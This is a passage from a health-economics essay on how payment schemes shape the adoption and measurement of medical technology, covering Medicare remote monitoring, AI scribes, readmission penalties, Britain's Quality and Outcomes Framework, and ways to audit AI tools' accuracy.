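In 2019 Medicare introduced separate monthly fees for remote patient monitoring, in which a device at home, such as a blood-pressure cuff, sends readings to a doctor's practice. One fee covers the device, and another covers the time staff spend on the readings. Together they come to about $90 a month per patient, or roughly $1,100 for a full year. That is about three times ACCESS's first-year rate of $360 for high blood pressure. The ACCESS rate depends on whether patients' blood pressure falls, but the monitoring fees do not.

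Medicare's spending on remote monitoring rose from about $15 million in 2019 to more than $300 million in 2022 and more than $500 million in 2024, according to reports by the health department's inspector general. Between 2019 and 2022 the number of patients grew about tenfold, from 55,000 to 570,000, so spending per patient roughly doubled. Some of the growth came from the pandemic, which kept patients at home, and again there is no comparison group unaffected by the fees.

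The inspector general also found that about 43% of monitored patients did not receive all three parts of the service: setting up the device, supplying it, and using the readings to manage treatment. In some cases there was a good reason, such as the patient already owning a device. But a practice that collects readings without using them adds cost without improving care.

The best evidence on quality is modestly favourable. In 2024 Mitchell Tang, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues compared Medicare patients with high blood pressure at practices that used monitoring heavily with patients at similar practices that used it little. Patients at the heavy-use practices filled about 3% more prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, which suggests that some doctors acted on the readings. Medicare also spent more on their care. The researchers used insurance claims, which don't include blood-pressure readings,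 so they couldn't tell whether the patients' blood pressure was better controlled.

Caroline Pearson of PHTI told Shryock that remote monitoring is an example of technology that raises costs under fee-for-service, and the spending figures support her claim. In 2026, Medicare began paying the device fee for patients who send readings on as few as two days a month, where it had required 16. This will help patients who need only a short period of monitoring, but it will also let providers bill for patients who have nearly stopped using the device.

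### AI scribes

AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, have spread even though neither Medicare nor private insurers pay a separate fee for them. Hospitals and practices therefore have to recover the cost by saving time, keeping doctors from quitting or billing more.

The randomised trials show modest time savings. In a trial published in 2025, Paul Lukac, John Mafi and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Physicians with one of the scribes spent about 10% less time on each note than the group without one. The other scribe produced no statistically significant saving. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which diluted any effect, and reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

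A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave a scribe to 66 clinicians in stages. Majid Afshar and colleagues found that the clinicians' scores for exhaustion and detachment from work improved clearly, and that they spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes less a day on notes. Their sense of fulfilment at work didn't improve significantly. The clinicians knew whether they had the scribe, so their expectations could explain some of the change in how they felt.

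The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat members of the Kaiser health plan in Northern California, reported wider use of scribes but not a larger effect. Over 63 weeks, more than 7,000 of its doctors used scribes in about 2.6 million visits and saved an estimated 15,800 hours, or about 22 seconds a visit. Doctors may still value scribes because typing during a visit is tiring and takes their attention off the patient.

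Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported in 2025 that the amount of work its physicians billed for rose by 11% after it introduced an AI scribe. The number of diagnoses per visit that raise payments from private Medicare plans also rose, by 14%. These are the group's own before-and-after figures, and its billing may have been rising anyway.

The $3,044 of extra billing per physician that Axios reported in April 2026 comes from a stronger study. Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had adopted scribes with others who hadn't. Adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed for 1.81 more "relative value units", Medicare's measure of physicians' work. Medicare credits a routine follow-up visit with 1.3 units and a more complex one with 1.92, so the additional visits account for more than half of the increase in units,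 and perhaps as much as 85%. The rest probably came from billing more for each visit.

Higher billing can be legitimate. Doctors who write their notes in a hurry leave things out, and a complete note can justify a higher charge that the doctor was already entitled to. Insurers in the San Francisco study didn't reject more claims from physicians with scribes. But a scribe can also prompt a doctor to record a minor condition that had no effect on the patient's treatment. In either case, the payer spends more for the same visit. If a scribe costs $2,500 a year, $3,044 in extra billing covers it and leaves the practice $544, even if the scribe saves no time.

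None of these studies tracked patients' health. The trials suggest that scribes make doctors' work somewhat more bearable, which may help patients indirectly. The billing evidence suggests a small response to payment, at least at one academic hospital. It also matters for the proposal to pay by the complexity of care, because AI now writes the notes that such a fee depends on.

### Organisations paid for the total cost of care

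PHTI argues that organisations that bear the total cost of their patients' care have been slow to adopt technology that keeps patients well, even though they should have a financial reason to use it. Its evidence is largely the survey in which only a third of 276 accountable care organisations (ACOs) used digital tools for opioid addiction.

*Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the survey, which was sent to 505 organisations between October 2021 and June 2022 and answered by 54.7% of them. About 27% of the organisations used remote therapy or symptom tracking, 15% used online peer-support groups and 9% used digital programmes that deliver behavioural therapy. Most of those that offered remote therapy or tracking referred patients elsewhere for it.

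That is weak evidence about whether paying for total cost leads to better technology. The survey had no comparison group of organisations without such contracts, so a third could be more or less than ordinary practices manage. Evidence that these tools work was also limited, so an organisation that declined to pay for them may have been making a careful decision. One of the programmes the survey named, reSET-O, came from Pear Therapeutics, which went bankrupt the following year.

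Staffing also seems to have mattered. Three quarters of the respondents whose organisations used at least one tool had an addiction specialist, compared with 19% of the rest. Addiction treatment is unusually short of specialists, and only about one respondent in eight said their organisation had enough staff for it, whereas a hospital that buys software to read scans already has radiologists and scanners. The survey also predates the current generation of AI. Doctors in most Medicare ACOs still receive a fee for each service, so their incentive to cut total costs is much weaker than under capitation.

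The survey does support the narrower conclusion that a reason to save money isn't enough to make an organisation use digital tools in place of staff. Pearson told Shryock that this is because organisations whose payment depends on total cost can't justify a tool by the revenue it brings in, and haven't found the evidence on health and savings convincing. If she is right, better trials would persuade them more than a higher fee would.

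Acemoglu and Finkelstein cite older studies in which hospitals adopted technology faster as fee-for-service insurance spread, and more slowly where managed care (insurance that restricts what it pays for) was common. Slower adoption wasn't always worse for patients. In 2002 the economists Laurence Baker and Ciaran Phibbs found that managed care slowed the spread of mid-level intensive care units for newborns but not of the most advanced ones. Seriously ill babies did better in the advanced units, so having fewer mid-level units may have helped some of them by leading to their treatment in an advanced one.

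A prepaid organisation can also adopt better methods and use them widely, as Kaiser did for high blood pressure in Northern California. It built a registry of members with the condition and moved many of them to a pill that combined two drugs. The share with controlled blood pressure rose from 44% in 2001 to 80% in 2009, while the national average for comparable health plans rose from 55% to 64%. Prepayment is only one possible reason for the difference, because Kaiser also employs or contracts with its own doctors and runs its own hospitals.

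Prepayment also does not remove the incentive to bill for more. Medicare pays private plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses, so Kaiser too can gain from AI scribes that write down everything. A better way to test total-cost payment would be to follow hospitals as more of their patients move into such contracts, and record which AI tools they buy, how accurate those tools are, and whether they keep the reviewers who catch the errors.

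## Can quality be measured well enough to reward it?

Paying for accuracy, scoring it in a tender and setting a legal limit on errors all require somebody to count the errors. Suppose that half of the imaging clinic's wrong readings are never discovered, whether a person or a tool made them. A $900 reward for each error avoided then changes the clinic's income by only $4.50 a scan. The clinic earns $20.50 with tool A and $12.50 with tool B, so it buys tool A. The reward would have to be more than $1,700 to make tool B the more profitable choice.

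The higher reward also gives the clinic more reason to hide errors. At $1,700 per error, hiding one error in every 100 scans earns the clinic $17 a scan, as much as it saves by running tool A instead of tool B.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Rewarding even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

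In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus on whatever it can measure. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus on it is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the worker's burden grows with effort. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

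Suppose the clinic's staff can spend spare time double-checking readings, which the payer can measure, or phoning patients to make sure they get treatment, which it can't. An hour of checking prevents $100 of harm and an hour of phoning prevents $60. If the measure is exact, the denominator is 1, so the bonus for an hour of checking should equal the harm it prevents minus the harm the lost phoning would have prevented. That is $70 if staff give up half an hour of phoning for each extra hour of checking, and $40 if they give up a full hour. If phoning prevents $120 of harm an hour and staff give up a full hour, the formula gives minus $20, so the payer should offer no bonus.

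Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, a home builder whose work is worthless unless he takes care in ways nobody can measure. The builder doesn't mind how he splits his time, so any bonus for finishing by the deadline makes him stop taking that care. A fixed price is therefore best, even if he is indifferent to risk. Doctors presumably do mind how they split their time, so the problem is at most this severe for them.

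One remedy in the model is to split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on fixed pay. AI could make this split easier for scans, because a payer can reward accurate readings and pay staff a flat amount for looking after patients. The split is harder for prescription renewals, because a clinician might notice a new tremor during the same visit.

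### Penalties for hospital readmissions

Medicare has tested a strong financial incentive tied to a narrow measure on a large scale. Since October 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of discharge. The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the cut can reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. One extra readmission for heart failure costs a hospital almost five times as much as the original stay, according to the *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

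Between 2010 and 2016, readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. MedPAC concluded that the penalties caused part of the fall.

How much of the improvement the penalties caused depends partly on what counts as a readmission. Hospitals increasingly kept patients for "observation", often on the same wards and with the same staff, without formally admitting them. MedPAC thought that this offset only a small share of the improvement. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, counted observation both as a first stay and as a return, and got a different answer. The table gives the change in readmission rates, in percentage points, from before the programme to after penalties began.

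| What counts as a hospital stay | Three penalised conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal admissions only | –1.48 | –1.13 |
| Formal admissions and observation | –0.66 | –0.76 |

When observation stays were counted, the penalised conditions did no better than the others. Other Medicare rules were pushing hospitals towards observation at the time, so the shift may not have been a deliberate attempt to avoid penalties, but it still distorted the measure.

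Readmission rates are adjusted for how sick patients are, and that adjustment also shifted. Ody, Msall and colleagues point out in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that a new electronic format let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. This made patients look sicker on paper, so the adjusted readmission rate fell without any change in care.

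*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals with more and less reason to expect a penalty, and attributes two thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses. Better care explains about half of that decrease, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) looked for a change in hospitals' behaviour at the point where the penalty starts to rise, and found little effect. The penalties probably reduced readmissions, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

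### The dispute over deaths

A hospital can also avoid a readmission by turning away somebody who needs a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million stays to see whether patients had died as a result. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme, by 0.49 points after Congress passed it, and by another 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia, the three increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the additional deaths were among people who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing them.

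Several replies weaken that reading. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used similar Medicare records and found that heart failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, and that this trend did not change when the programme was introduced. MedPAC found that hospitals where readmissions fell more also tended to have slightly larger falls in deaths.

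In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Gupta gives another reason why deaths after discharge may rise. A hospital that keeps more patients alive during their stay discharges more very sick people, some of whom die at home. Among heart failure patients, deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. When Gupta counted both, he found fewer deaths from heart attacks and no meaningful change for the other two conditions. Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, and found no significant increase after penalties began.

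The evidence therefore leans against the penalties having caused many deaths. But careful researchers disagreed because the answer depended on when they started counting deaths from, even though death is about the easiest outcome to record and Medicare had data on millions of patients. A payer that rewards an AI tool for its patients' survival will face the same choice with far fewer patients.

### Britain's payments to family doctors

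Britain tried a broader scheme in April 2004, when the National Health Service (NHS) began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The framework had more than 150 indicators, and its payments made up 20–25% of a practice's income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of it. The table gives the median change in recorded quality, in percentage points, compared with what earlier trends predicted.

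| Kind of care | One year after payments began | Three years after they began | Three years after they ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | –18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as checking diabetics' feet | +24.3 | +10.1 | –46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | –0.7 | –12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | –2.8 |

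For simple tasks and for results, the payments seem to have sped up improvements that would have happened anyway. Indicators that started with low scores improved most. Many others were already close to 100%, so they had little room to improve, which makes the three-year figures look worse than they otherwise might.

The drop when payments ended is larger than the gain when they began, partly because the two columns cover different indicators. For indicators with data on both, the median gain at three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. Scotland is a cleaner comparison because it ended the payments in 2016 while England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that recorded quality fell on 12 of 16 indicators within a year and was still lower on 10 of them after three years.

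Some of that fall was in record-keeping rather than in care, because the scheme treated a missing measurement as a missed target. Suppose 70% of a practice's patients have controlled blood pressure, and the practice records a reading for 90% of them. Its score is 63%. If the payments stop and it records readings for only 70%, the score falls to 49%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. In Scotland, the largest drops were in tasks that doctors recorded by ticking a box, and there was no change in flu vaccinations or clot-preventing drugs.

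Some medical practices also gamed the payment scheme. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those from other times of the year, and were at the target.

The effects on health are less clear. Hospital admissions for conditions the scheme covered fell by about 8% within three years compared with other admissions, but other programmes were also targeting them. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in similar countries.

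As the multitask model predicts, unrewarded care suffered, but only a little. The 19 unrewarded indicators with data ended up about 2 points below trend after three years, and patients reported slightly less continuity with their doctor. British doctors neglected unrewarded work much less than the builder in the extreme case. Weaker financial incentives may work nearly as well. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) studied an area of east London where 29 of 36 practices left the scheme without losing income, and found only a small reduction afterwards.

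### Easier patients

A clinic can improve its score by treating patients who are less likely to do badly. As in the earlier example, suppose one scan in five is difficult, and tool A makes one error per 100 easy scans and 11 per 100 difficult ones. If the clinic sends the difficult patients elsewhere, tool A's error rate drops from 3% to 1%, which is tool B's rate on all patients. With the $900 reward, the clinic then earns $34 a scan. With tool B, it couldn't earn more than $26 a scan this way, even if the tool never misread an easy scan, because tool B has fewer errors to eliminate.

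The payer can prevent this by comparing tool A's error rate with the human reader's on easy scans. Both are 1%, so the clinic gets no bonus. But the payer then has to know which scans are easy.

Medicare adjusts its readmission penalties for patients' recorded illnesses, but the adjustment still misses a lot. Healthier people tend to join private Medicare plans, so hospitals in areas where those plans are popular are left with sicker patients in traditional Medicare, the only patients the programme has counted. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimates that correcting for this would move $284–297 million a year between hospitals, more than half of total penalties. This distortion arose without anyone picking patients to raise a score. The estimate relies on the popularity of private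 plans as a stand-in for illness that the records miss.

Such errors also weaken the incentive, because a hospital that expects a penalty whatever it does has little reason to improve. Ziedan and Kaestner cite a finding that 53% of hospitals received a penalty in each of the first five years, and argue that this mostly reflects the patients those hospitals treat.

### Crediting the right tool

About two thirds of readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when they depend mainly on the patient and on other doctors, but the hospital still pays the penalty for them. If the hospital buys an AI tool that predicts who will return, hires nurses to phone those patients and starts a home-visit service, a fall in readmissions doesn't show which of the three to pay for.

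A payer could have the hospital switch the tool on for a random half of its patients, but detecting a fall in readmissions from 20% to 18% would take roughly 6,000 patients in each half. The average hospital in Chopra and colleagues' study had about 360 heart failure cases in its records for the penalty calculation. Adida and Dai prefer paying for a technology's own quality partly because the payer then doesn't have to trace the benefit in each case.

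A tool can also score well by reflecting what clinicians already know. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. It did so 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it did so 53% of the time, little better than chance. Paying a hospital based on the 87% figure would reward it for what its doctors already suspected.

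### Results that arrive late

Congress created the readmission penalties in March 2010, and officials published the formula in August 2011. The first penalties were based on patients discharged between July 2008 and June 2011, before any hospital had seen the formula. Later penalties have also used three years of older records. On the same timetable, a clinic that replaced a bad AI tool in 2026 could still be losing money because of that tool in 2029.

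Measuring quality over a shorter period brings the reward closer to the decision but leaves fewer cases to judge by. Medicare will soon use two years of data instead of three and include patients in private plans. According to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*, the change won't affect penalties for several years, and Hoffman worries that the shorter period may make hospitals' actual performance harder to see.

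The alternative, which ACCESS uses, is to pay for an early sign, such as lower blood pressure, instead of waiting to count strokes. The risk is that the early sign improves but the later result doesn't, as may have happened in Britain.

### What AI changes about measurement

AI removes one obstacle to measuring quality, which is the difficulty of comparing performance on the same cases. Nobody knows how a radiologist would have read last year's scans on a better day, but software can keep every input, output and version number at almost no cost, so a payer can run the same stored scans through two tools and see where they disagree. The payer still needs somebody to judge which tool was right.

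The payer doesn't need experts to re-read every scan. Suppose the clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, and the payer picks 200 at random for experts to re-read without knowing what the AI concluded. At $100 each, the re-reads cost $2 per scan the clinic reads, less than the $3 per scan that society gains from using tool B instead of tool A. Each error in the sample represents 50, so the payer multiplies its $900 reward by 50. On average the clinic then loses $900 for every error, including the ones nobody finds. A random sample is much better than waiting for complaints, which reveal an unknown share of errors.

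With a sample of only 200 scans, the bonus depends partly on luck. The human reader would average four errors and tool B two, but in about one year in seven tool B would make at least four and earn no bonus. A clinic with 100,000 scans could have 1,000 of them re-read for $1 a scan, and with that sample tool B would almost never miss the bonus by chance. Small adopters would have to pool their samples or accept a weaker reward, as the noise term in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies.

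Few adopters seem close to measuring quality well. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, including AI. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The survey dates from 2023, and checking a model once is much less than monitoring it continuously. Regulators' data don't make up for this. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reports of harm that the FDA had received about some 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. The system was designed for machines that break, so it is poorly suited to errors such as a missed tumour.

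AI might do some of the checking. In 2025 a Stanford team led by Zhongnan Fang ran several models alongside a commercial tool that looks for brain bleeds, and used their agreement on 2,919 scans to grade how much to trust each of the tool's results. Experts could concentrate on the scans where the models disagree. But models trained on similar data may share blind spots, and experts who look only at disagreements will miss errors that all the models make. So some of the scans they check have to be chosen at random.

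The records that a payer uses to judge difficulty are easier to inflate. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that from 2012 to 2016, before AI wrote clinical notes, American hospitals moved patients into higher-severity payment groups, which brought in at least $1.2 billion more. The shift was most notable in heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, all of which the readmission programme covers. AI scribes that list every minor condition make this easier. If the imaging clinic labelled 40% of its scans difficult when only 20% were, the human reader's expected error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and the payer would pay another $9 a scan. The clinic would receive this extra money whichever tool it used, so it would still choose tool B, whereas hidden errors can change which tool it buys.

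It matters most who counts the errors. Ho and colleagues recommend independent measurement instead of relying on the data that providers submit to get paid. Independent measurement is fairly easy with scans, because a payer can take them straight from storage and the clinic can't know in advance which ones the payer will choose. It is harder with an AI that renews prescriptions, because the stored conversation may leave out the symptom that mattered.
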